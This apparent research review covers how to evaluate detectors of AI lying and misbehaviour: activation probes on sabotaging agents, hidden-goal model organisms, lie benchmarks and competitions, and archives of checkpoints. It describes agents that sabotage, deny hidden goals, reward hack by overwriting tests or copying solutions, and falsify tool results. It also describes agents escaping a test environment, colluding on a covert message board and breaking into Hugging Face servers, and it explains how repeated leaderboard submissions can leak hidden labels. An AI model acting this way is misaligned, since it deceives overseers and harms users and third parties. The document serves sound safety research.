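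To monitor an agent, the researchers pause after each step and add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert "No." as the agent's reply and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes." The step's score is the difference:

$$\text{score} = s(\text{"No."}) - s(\text{"Yes."})$$

If something harmless about the conversation raises both scores equally, the subtraction removes it. Only the probe's reaction to the denial remains.

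The main test used the sabotage tasks described earlier, from 14 scenarios in the SHADE-Arena collection. The best probe distinguished steps after the start of the sabotage from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a larger collection in which agents administer computer systems, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. With an FPR of 1% per step on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

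The probes also worked on most of the hidden-goal denials that had defeated the detectors in Cooney and colleagues' study. Hollinsworth's team tested seven of those model organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender. Two organisms denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. Once the researchers removed the reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

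### Why the results differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their success to the larger dataset and more powerful probes. The sabotage tests provide good evidence that the dataset helped, since AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose as the training data grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000 and had not levelled off. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from combining datasets, but each of their training runs used far fewer examples, and many of their labels were in doubt. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that under 1% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, which should make it easier for a detector to learn something more general than the quirks of each setting.

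Larger probes seem to matter less. On most of the bigger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe reached 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89.

A detector's performance probably depends a great deal on the model it monitors. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Hopkins and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen model with 235 billion parameters could detect lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when simply asked, while their smaller models were close to chance. Some of the apparent progress in detectors may therefore come from models becoming better at representing whether a statement is true.

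The hidden-goal tests support this interpretation. As a simple comparison that needs no training data, Hollinsworth's team asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much more probability it gave to "No" than to "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. So the 153,000 training transcripts can't be what made these lies detectable. The choice of examples may have helped, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor did not flag. They also trained a separate probe for each organism. Training clearly helped on the sabotage tests, where the best probes caught more than the model's own answers did at an FPR of 1%.

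It is hard to say how much better the newer probe is than Zhang and colleagues' without running both on the same examples. Zhang and colleagues' probe ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model that was only rereading another agent's transcript. The probe could detect a contradiction between the report and the tool log, but it had no access to anything in the agent's internal state that wasn't in the transcript. The AUROCs in the two studies are almost the same (0.979 and 0.987), but the tests use different tasks and different definitions of a case.

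### The limits of these tests

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in FIBS. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, although most current agents reason before they act. The models they probed wrote almost none of the text. Most of the situations are artificial, and the researchers say false alarms may be a problem in real use.

They also worry that a probe may miss a goal that is only active some of the time. Their own organism promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, and behaves normally for users on the free tier. At an FPR of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when an enterprise user asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free-tier user asked. The researchers suggest that the model might not believe it has the goal when the user is on the free tier. An auditor who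 questioned the model only as a free-tier user would find nothing, and might approve a model that misleads its enterprise customers.

The choice of threshold makes the sabotage results look somewhat better than they would be in use. For each detector, the researchers set the threshold at the score that 1% of the harmless steps in the test exceeded, so the FPR was 1% by construction. A developer would have to set the threshold beforehand, on other data, and might get a different FPR. The researchers also didn't fix the wording of the question in advance. On BashArena they used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general one had caused false alarms in long episodes. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 for one probe, but a developer worried about some other kind of misbehaviour wouldn't know to ask that question.

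An FPR of 1% per step is also high for an agent. A SHADE-Arena episode has about 34 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 29% of harmless episodes would have at least one. The share is probably lower in practice.

Even if a detector raised no false alarms on these episodes, its FPR would remain quite uncertain. With no false alarms on $n$ independent controls, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about $3/n$. SHADE-Arena has 350 honest episodes for each agent, so the limit would be 0.86%. If one real episode in 10,000 involved sabotage, a detector at that limit would raise about 86 false alarms for every case of sabotage. Showing that the FPR is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless episodes with no false alarms. Those episodes would also have to resemble the work that agents do for real users, and 350 episodes from 14 scenarios are a narrow sample of that work.

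The cases are also unrepresentative, because the SHADE-Arena saboteurs were following instructions. Among the tests on agents, only Zhang's involved lies that nobody had asked for, and it had the fewest cases.

These tests also don't show whether a detector would give a warning in time, because they count every step from the start of the sabotage as a separate case. Suppose an agent deletes the backups in its first harmful step and spends the next nine hiding the evidence. A probe that missed the deletion but flagged the other nine steps would have a true positive rate of 90%.

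## Shared test sets with hidden labels

Two groups that test detectors on different examples, as Zhang's and Hollinsworth's teams did, can't tell whose detector is better. If each group also holds its own labels, only its own discipline stops it from adjusting the detector until the results look good. A *reference set* addresses both problems because every group scores the same examples, and someone else keeps the labels until the groups have submitted their scores. Some labels may still be wrong, but every group is tested against the same ones.

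### How EDRN lends its specimens

EDRN's *Specimen Reference Sets* lists collections for seven organs or groups of organs, from one set for the colon to four for the lung. The colon set has specimens from 50 people with colorectal cancer, 50 with pathologist-confirmed adenomas, and 50 whose colonoscopy found no polyps. EDRN gathered the specimens at four sites in North America and marks each sample only with an eight-digit barcode.

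A laboratory has to apply to EDRN for a set. On the application form, it states how it will analyse its data, whether the set is large enough to show that the marker is useful, and whether it needs a training set in addition to the blinded test set. It also states whether it will deposit all its raw data with EDRN's Data Management and Coordinating Center, so that EDRN can compare the marker with others on the same specimens. Reviewers can approve the request, ask for a revision, or reject it if they think it has little merit.

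According to EDRN's *Biomarker Reference Sets for Cancers in Women (BRSCW)*, the tubes carry randomly ordered labels, so a laboratory can't tell whether a tube holds a control, a replicate, or pooled samples from patients with cancer or benign disease. The coordinating center keeps the key to the labels, so nobody can interpret the measurements until the laboratory has returned them to the center. The replicates presumably let the center check whether a laboratory gets the same result twice from the same material.

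*The Early Detection Research Network's Specimen Reference Sets* describes the system as both a "facilitator" and a "brake", because researchers try a marker on a reference set before EDRN commits to a full-scale study. The colon set is large enough to stop a poor marker but too small to approve a good one for screening the public. If a marker flagged 40 of the 50 cancers, the 95% interval for its TPR would run from roughly 67% to 89%. If it flagged none of the 50 healthy people, its FPR could still be as high as 6%.

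### Liars' Bench

In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks released Liars' Bench, a shared collection of lies for AI researchers. It contains 72,863 labelled lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. The benchmark classifies lies in two ways, which Cadenza Labs, the research group behind it, describes in *Red Team*, a call for new datasets. The first is whether the model lies about the world or about itself, including its abilities and past actions. The second is whether the lie is *encouraged*, for example by an instruction or a role, or *inherent*, meaning that the model learned it in training.

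*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's results for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Like the Apollo probe, this probe was trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions.

| Dataset | What the model does | Lie about | Reason | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Tries to convince the user of something false about itself | Itself | Encouraged | 1.00 |
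| Instructed Deception | States falsehoods when told to | The world | Encouraged | 0.95 |
| Insider Trading | Lies about trading on inside information | Itself | Encouraged | 0.93 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | The world | Inherent | 0.41 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | Itself | Inherent | 0.12 |

The other two datasets come from models that researchers fine-tuned to lie. On one of these datasets, in which the model denies knowing the user's gender, the probe's AUROC was 0.45. A developer who had tested this probe only on encouraged lies would have thought it nearly perfect. On the other three models, its average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.57.

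A language-model judge did best overall but couldn't detect the lies in the Knowledge Report. The sentence "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself caught these lies.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, changed the detectors and their training data but kept the benchmark as the test. They added 1,000 training examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tried seven kinds of probe on a Mistral model, at a fifth and at two-thirds of its depth. At the greater depth, six of the seven had an AUROC below 0.2 on the Knowledge Report. The seventh, trained on half of the Knowledge Report's labels, reached 0.95 on the other half, so the activations again contained information that the other probes missed. Moving to the greater depth raised the simplest probe's AUROC from 0.76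 to 0.84 on the Convincing Game but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on Harm-Pressure Choice, so neither depth was better for every kind of lie.

Even with a common benchmark, scores may not be comparable. Moustafa and colleagues average Mistral's results over four datasets, and so do Al Zami and colleagues, but only two of the four are the same.

Liars' Bench also isn't a blinded test, because anyone can download its labels. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, built their probe by recording a model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. When the existing version of that method failed on the benchmark's Knowledge Report, they added characters who deny knowing things, and a second probe that compares questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. They acknowledge that this made the Knowledge Report development data. Their average AUROC on Llama rose to 0.906,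 compared with 0.778 for an ordinary probe at the same layer, but this doesn't measure how the new detector would do on lies its designers had never seen.

### Aletheia's Quest

A competition in July 2026 came closer to a blinded test. Cadenza Labs ran it with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University that gives researchers remote access to large models. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, funded it. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams made the datasets beforehand. The organisers had told dataset makers not to publish anything until the competition was over.

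According to EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part, 30 teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector to at least one of two tracks. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, ask the suspect model further questions and consult a small "trusted" judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, detectors could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and ranged from 27 billion to 120 billion parameters. Some were fine-tuned versions with their own styles of lying, including a Gemma model that called Somalia a type of pasta. Each detector had 30 minutes to score 400 examples, without internet access.

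Teams could submit a detector every half hour and see its score on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The final ranking depended on ten other datasets that the teams had not seen. The table gives AUROCs on the validation sets, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' language-model judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
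| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers' simple judge scored almost perfectly on Iris before anyone entered, so Iris was little use for telling a good detector from a very good one. The same judge scored close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI found Iris trivial and would have preferred more sets as hard as Notus.

AUROC makes Iris look easier than it would be in use. The judge's balanced accuracy on Iris was only 0.821 at its own threshold. The organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks lies, even if its threshold is badly placed. Choosing one measure before the start would have been better.

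EleutherAI's black-box detector, in which the judge checked the suspect's claims against its own knowledge, did almost as well as the white-box one. EleutherAI suspects that this was partly because most of the lies concerned facts that a judge could check. If so, the competition shows little about how useful activations would be for detecting lies about a model's own goals. On the last day, SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box one.

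Scores on the hidden datasets were much lower. Al Zami and colleagues later compared their detectors with the published final results on the eight hidden datasets they could run. The top white-box entry averaged 0.868 on those eight, so the detector that led the leaderboard with 0.97 must have scored at least 0.1 lower on them, assuming its team entered it for the final ranking.

Some of that loss may come from *leaderboard overfitting*, in which a team tunes its detector to the particular examples behind the public score. But the hidden datasets also contained different kinds of lies. The best white-box entry on one of them scored 0.99, while the best on transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing and hidden roles, scored only 0.61, which a random direction in the model's activations will sometimes match. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by holding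 back some examples of Iris and Notus and also scoring the final detectors on those.

Al Zami and colleagues' own detector also did worse than expected from its benchmark score. They finalized their method before reading any of the hidden examples. It averaged 0.657 on the eight datasets, while the ordinary probe it had beaten on Liars' Bench averaged 0.784. Tuning to the Knowledge Report may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the models were different and the main analysis left out the suspects' written reasoning. The detector reached 0.758 when that reasoning was included.

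The winner can also change on a new test set. In a competition to detect forged identity documents, one team did far better than the rest on the main test set, but another team came first on a private one (Korshunov, 2025).

### How repeated submissions reveal the labels

A team can extract hidden labels from its scores without having a detector at all. Suppose it submits a random list of "lie" and "honest" for a test set of $n$ examples and sees the accuracy. If the accuracy is below 50%, the team reverses the list. With 400 examples, a list treated this way will be right about 52% of the time on average. After $k$ such lists, the team gives each example the label that most of the lists gave it. Its expected accuracy is then about

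$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Submissions | Apparent accuracy on 400 examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 66% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 50% |

A team that submits every half hour for a month makes about 1,500 submissions. There is no sign that anyone in Aletheia's Quest did this, and an organiser who read the code would notice. But a team that tunes its detector honestly uses the same information whenever it keeps a change because the score went up.

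EleutherAI's team made around 290 detector modules in a month, with coding agents doing much of the work, and used most of its submissions to test specific hypotheses. As its score neared the maximum, the team stopped relying on the leaderboard to choose between methods and built its own collection of 6,168 examples from 28 sources. This was sensible, because a gap of a few thousandths between two detectors on the leaderboard could easily be luck. If each of the six combinations of validation set and model family had 400 examples, half of them lies, a mean AUROC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.005. Comparing two detectors on the same examples is only somewhat more precise.

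The keeper of a test set can let teams practise as much as they like on public examples but give them only a few scores on the hidden ones. A team that receives ten scores on 400 examples learns little about the hidden labels, even if it is trying to cheat. The final ranking should use examples on which no team has been scored.

### Choosing controls and a measure

Hiding the labels doesn't help if a detector can predict them from an irrelevant feature of the answers. Of Llama's 139 lies in the Knowledge Report dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, but only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers were. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes seemed to do well on this dataset for the same reason. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the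 honest denials.

To test whether their probes detected anything else, they kept only the 190 responses that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." That probe's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.712, within the range that random directions reached. The probe built from answerable and unanswerable questions scored 0.793, slightly above that range.

Even when the replies are identical, judges can use the question as a clue. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same denial. Three judges who saw only these conversations had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They were probably relying on their own knowledge, because a question that one language model can answer can usually be answered by another. A harder control would keep the question and the reply the same and change only what the model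 knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this with two model organisms that both denied having the same goal, though only one had it.

For sets made with fine-tuned models, Al Zami and colleagues also recommend running the transcripts through the original model, without the fine-tuning. If a probe on the original model can separate the lies from the honest answers, the text itself must contain enough information to tell them apart, and the set is a poor test of whether a detector can read the fine-tuned model's internal state.

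The keeper should also report the TPR at a fixed FPR, as EDRN's users would expect for a screening test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or other tool output. At an FPR of 1%, one detector caught 0.5% of the attacks and a language-model judge caught 57.4%, even though their AUROCs were closer, at 0.82 and 0.90.

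Setting a threshold for a fixed false positive rate (FPR) requires many honest examples. Several of the hidden datasets in Aletheia's Quest had 200 or fewer, so a threshold for an FPR of 1% would depend on only the one or two highest-scoring examples. With 1,000, it would depend on ten. The data used to set the threshold also matter. On Liars' Bench, the standard threshold is the score that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed. An ordinary probe on Llama's middle layer separated lies from honest answers well on Knowledge Report, with an AUROC of 0.936, but at that threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

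### Access for probes

EDRN can send a laboratory a tube of blood, but sending a transcript isn't enough for a probe, which needs the model's activations. Sending those is possible but cumbersome. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each, so at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 1.3 megabytes, and 400 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would take up roughly 500 gigabytes. Stored activations also wouldn't help a detector that asks the suspect model a follow-up question, because the model has to process the new question.

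NDIF keeps the model on its own computers and lets researchers run experiments on it remotely. Al Zami and colleagues, who lacked the hardware to run such models, obtained all their activations this way and analysed them on an ordinary processor. Remote access doesn't by itself keep a test blind, though, since the researchers can still read the transcripts and may guess many of the labels.

A stricter method is to have teams submit code. For Aletheia's Quest, each team handed in a notebook and the organisers ran it on NDIF against the hidden data, so the team never saw the transcripts or activations its code read. The organisers also had to check that entries followed the rules. In the first week, the team yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, far ahead of everyone else, but the organisers later disqualified the entry for using a stronger judge than they allowed.

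The keeper must make sure that every probe reads the right model. Fine-tuned models often come as an *adapter*, a small file of changes to the original weights. Al Zami and colleagues couldn't run two of the ten hidden datasets because access to the adapters was restricted. They also report that a late correction to the starter code left it unclear whether the adapters were switched on in the official white-box runs of the Qwen models, so some probes may have read a model that had not been trained to lie. A routine test before scoring, such as asking the model a question that only the fine-tuned version answers falsely, would have shown whether the adapters were on.

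Developers of the most capable models are unlikely to give an outside keeper their weights. A developer could instead run other groups' code on its own computers and send the scores to an independent body that holds the labels. This is close to EDRN's arrangement, in which the laboratory makes the measurements and the coordinating center has the key. A developer whose own detector is in the comparison should submit a fixed copy of it before receiving the transcripts.

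### When to retire a set

*Position* (2025), which argues for competitions as a source of fresh tests, treats test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, a black-box monitor that calls a commercial model leaks the whole test set the first time it runs. The concern is reasonable because the transcripts could end up in a future judge's training data. Aletheia's Quest avoided this by blocking outside calls.

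Its hidden datasets have nevertheless lost much of their value as a blinded test. Al Zami and colleagues scored them after the competition and published separate results for each of the eight. Anyone who designs a detector after reading those results is in the same position as someone who has studied the Knowledge Report. The datasets are still useful for training and practice, but a new blinded comparison needs new datasets.

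A large developer can afford to replace the test sets. Cadenza Labs offered each team of dataset makers up to $27,000, including computing costs, so nine datasets would cost at most $243,000 at that rate. The keeper of the test sets could commission the next edition before releasing the current one, and run a few unchanged detectors on both to see whether the new examples are harder.

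## Stored checkpoints and transcripts as specimen banks

In phase 3, a developer runs a detector on records from before anyone knew about the misbehaviour, to find out how early the detector would have flagged it. A *specimen bank* is a collection of checkpoints, transcripts and related records that a developer keeps to test detectors on later, much as cancer researchers store blood for testing.

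### Two clocks

The developer first has to decide whether to measure lead time back from the harmful act within an episode or from the first checkpoint in training that misbehaves. A monitor might flag an act ten steps ahead and still detect nothing in checkpoints from before the model learned to do it.

In an invented example, a bank holds ten episodes in which an agent disabled its logging (the cases) and 100 harmless episodes (the controls). Pepe and colleagues start from the largest acceptable FPR, here 5%, and use the controls to find the threshold that gives it. If five of the controls score 70 or more at each point in the table, the threshold is 70. The developer then applies that threshold to the cases at every distance from the act, much as in the PSA study.

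| Case | 20 steps before | 10 steps before | 5 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | **72** | **88** | **95** |
| B | 20 | 41 | **75** | **91** |
| C | **74** | **78** | **83** | **90** |
| D | 15 | 22 | 30 | **71** |
| E | 40 | 55 | 68 | **84** |
| F | 28 | **71** | 64 | **93** |
| G | 12 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
| H | 50 | 66 | **79** | **88** |
| I | 31 | 38 | **72** | **77** |
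| J | 22 | 29 | 45 | **80** |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |

If the developer needs five steps' warning to stop the agent, the relevant true positive rate is 50%, not 90%. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval around that 50% runs from about 24% to 76%.

Case F scored above the threshold ten steps before the act but below it five steps before. If the first flag stops the agent, F counts as caught, and the detector has caught six cases by the five-step mark. But a false alarm at any of the four checks would then stop a harmless episode too. Between 5 and 20 of the 100 harmless episodes would have at least one false alarm, so the developer might need a higher threshold to bring the rate back to 5%.

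Harmless episodes have no act to count back from, so the developer can pair each one with a case and score it at the same step numbers. If the agent in case A disabled the logging at step 60, the harmless episode paired with it is scored at steps 40, 50, 55 and 59. Without this pairing, a detector whose scores rise with transcript length would appear to predict the act.

Short episodes are another problem, because an agent that misbehaves at step 12 has no score from 20 steps earlier. If these episodes are left out, the 20-step column describes only slow misbehaviour. Pepe and colleagues warn of the same bias in cancer studies, where choosing patients with many stored samples favours slow-growing tumours. They also find it hard to say how long a person must stay healthy to count as a control. Similarly, an agent may look harmless only because its episode ended early.

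Some evidence suggests that activations give a warning during an episode. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* studies *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. Its classifiers estimated from activations at every token whether the model was hacking, and the signal often appeared early in the chain of thought and persisted. Researchers had fine-tuned these models, so a model that learned to hack by itself might show the signal later or not at all.

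For the training clock, a case is a whole training run that ends in misbehaviour, and a control is a run that does not. A developer of the largest models may have only a handful of such runs, too few to estimate a TPR. Small models are more practical. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* releases three environments in which a four-billion-parameter Qwen model learns to hack, for example by overwriting the tests of its code or flattering the user of a medical chatbot. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* offers coding environments with known loopholes and tracks the hacking rate during training. A researcher could repeat such a run fifty times, save checkpoints throughout, and calculate the TPR at each distance from the first hack.

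The first hack is hard to find because a model that hacks once in a million attempts will show no hacks in an ordinary sample. EleutherAI tried to measure the rate while it was still low. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks and used the copy's reasoning to begin the original model's reasoning. This made hacks common enough to count, and the researchers corrected for how unlikely the original model was to start that way. Early in training, the method still underestimated the hacking rate by orders of magnitude. The date on which a behaviour is first detected therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for it, and so does any lead time counted back from that date.

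### What to store

The developer has to choose what to save before knowing which detectors it will want to test.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the checkpoint, with any adapter | A probe needs the model's activations, and some detectors ask the model new questions |
| Full transcript, with system prompt, reasoning and tool results | Reviewers need it to label the episode, and detectors need it as input |
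| Time of every action | Nobody can calculate lead time in hours, or line up several agents, without it |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and the limit on reasoning | The developer may want to generate more episodes under the same conditions |
| Versions of the tools and surrounding software | A change in the software can change what the agent was able to do |
| Stage of training | It places the checkpoint on the training clock |
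| Alerts and interventions at the time | Staff may have changed what the agent did next |
| Later outcome, and who decided it | This is the label, and someone may need to correct it |

Gaps in these records complicated the largest outside review of agent misbehaviour so far, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Restarts of the agents' computing environment had erased parts of many transcripts. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the agents had also falsified some tool results. A bank should therefore keep a second log of tool results where the agents can't access it.

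It usually doesn't need to keep activations. In a standard language model, the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $j$ depend only on the weights $\theta$ and the tokens $t$ up to that point:

$$x_j^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(t_1, \dots, t_j;\ \theta)$$

The developer can therefore run the stored text through the stored weights to recover the activations. Sampling settings don't matter, because the text is already fixed. But the text must be exactly what the model processed, including formatting markers and hidden reasoning. If the software shortened a long conversation partway through, the developer also needs to know what text remained at each step. Different hardware or numerical precision can shift the results slightly, so it's worth saving a few original activations to check against.

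Recomputing activations also saves a lot of space. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the 1.3 megabytes per token calculated earlier for Llama 3.3 70B, activations for about 107,000 tokens would take up the same space, and METR's transcripts were often many millions of tokens long.

If the original model's weights are gone, another model can read the transcript instead, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, but a probe on that model misses any information that only the original model held. A later checkpoint of the same model may be worse than another model for measuring lead time, even though it seems a better substitute. Its response to an old transcript may come from training that took place after the transcript was recorded, which would make the probe appear to have predicted the misbehaviour.

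### When archived records can support a strong claim

Medical researchers used to treat any study of old specimens as weak evidence, but Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009) argued in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* that some deserve more trust. The paper covers tests that guide cancer treatment, not tests that screen for cancer. Two large trials of such treatment tests each needed many thousands of patients and nearly a decade to reach first results, by which time the test might be obsolete.

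Simon and colleagues set four conditions. The right-hand column is an adaptation, not something they proposed.

| Condition for archived tissue | Counterpart for AI records |
|---|---|
| Enough tissue from enough patients in a prospective trial, and patients who clearly represent that trial | Enough episodes from a planned evaluation or deployment, saved under a rule that did not depend on how they turned out |
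| A test that researchers have validated for use on archived tissue | Evidence that the detector gives the same score on a stored episode as it would have given live |
| A written plan, made before testing, for one completely defined classifier | A locked detector, with its threshold and the lead times of interest fixed in writing |
| Confirmation on specimens from at least one similar but separate study | A repeat on another training run or incident, preferably at another developer |

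They call a study that follows such a plan "prospective–retrospective", because the tissue is old but the researchers fixed the rules in advance. In their grading scheme, a result from a suitable trial's archive counts as level II evidence alone, and as level I, the highest, if at least one more such study agrees. Results from tissue in an observational registry can reach level II, but only with two or more confirming studies. Results from tissue that hospitals collected without a plan stay at level IV or V.

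A complete set of runs from a planned evaluation might be the closest AI equivalent to a trial archive. Routine logs would resemble a registry, and transcripts that staff selected after an incident would rank lowest. Even a good archive becomes less reliable with repeated use. Simon and colleagues point out that testing many markers on tissue from one trial makes false discoveries more likely, which is the selection optimism described earlier for probes.

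Most existing archives are probably convenience samples, and deletion rules can distort them badly. If a developer keeps only the transcripts its old monitor flagged, the archive can overstate the true positive rate of new detectors that resemble that monitor. Suppose misbehaviour occurred in 100 episodes, the old monitor flagged 40 of them, and the developer deleted the other 60 transcripts after a month. A new detector that catches 36 of the remaining 40 appears to have a true positive rate of 90%, but if it would have caught only 18 of the deleted 60, its real rate is 54%.

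The developer can avoid this by saving a random sample of unflagged episodes before deleting the rest. If it keeps one in 20, each case in the sample stands for 20. In this example the sample would contain about three cases, so the estimate would be rough, but it would no longer favour the old monitor.

Privacy limits what a developer can keep. Transcripts of real use contain personal details, business secrets and passwords. Replacing these with placeholders protects people but changes the text, and therefore the model's activations. The developer could test a detector on both versions of a few consenting users' transcripts to see how much its scores change. If users can have their transcripts deleted, the developer should at least record how many were deleted and whether any showed deceptive or dangerous behaviour. Runs from training and internal testing are easier to keep for years because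 they need not contain customers' data, but they represent real use less well.

### Finding cases that nobody has labelled

An archive may contain kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. In one test, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that looked up the official solution to a coding problem in the project's version history. The model described this as a routine step, and identified it as cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the issue.

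Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for finding such cases. It splits episodes into single actions, and a language model summarises each action without the details of the particular project. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. The user divides the episodes into $K$ groups, such as different models on the same benchmark. At each point $p$ on the map, the tool compares the density $f_g$ of one group's actions with the average density of the others:

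$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

A person then reads some of the actions where $\Delta_g$ is high and decides whether they are misbehaviour.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map showed an unusual cluster of version-history actions by one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The model was copying the original code, which was still in the history. Finding this took less than ten minutes of human reading. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

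Zhong and colleagues measured the reduction in reviewing effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear misbehaviour. On three collections, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 in the order the tool suggested, and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. From these averages, they estimate that the tool reduces effort by a factor of 6 to 23. The reduction was smallest on Commit0, where cheating was common enough to find quickly by chance.

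Hodoscope has no TPR or FPR because it only produces candidates for a human to judge. It can't show that an archive is free of misbehaviour, because behaviour that every group shares won't stand out. The cases it finds are unusually distinctive, so a detector tested only on them will probably look better than it is. Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the misbehaviour they found to the prompts of weaker language-model monitors, which raised the monitors' AUROC by up to 0.065. The episodes those descriptions came from can no longer be used to test the monitors.

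The tool could also help with the training clock. If the groups were early and late checkpoints of one model, the map would show what the model had started doing between them.

### The Hugging Face incident as a retrospective case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents cooperated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 begins almost three months earlier. The last column below shows how long each event came before the first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers, early on 11 July.

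| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first write a file of their own to a shared software service | 82 days |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message for other agents there | 59 days |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the service; an internal team notices disallowed access around this time | 45 days |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue | 14 days |
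| 5 July | After the service fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and start to rebuild it | 5 days |
| 8 July | Agents set up a board on the rebuilt service | 2½ days |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and the next day to the connection with Hugging Face | 8 days after |

A detector's lead time could therefore be two days or two months, depending on which of these events it is meant to detect. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July were correct, but the attack still happened. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

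OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of past training and evaluation runs, using millions of recorded episodes to study how severe the misalignment was. METR, a research organisation, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later, and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope.

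METR's team could not read that much text in six days, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive. Its summaries are useful for working out what happened, but they would be a poor reference standard for testing another detector.

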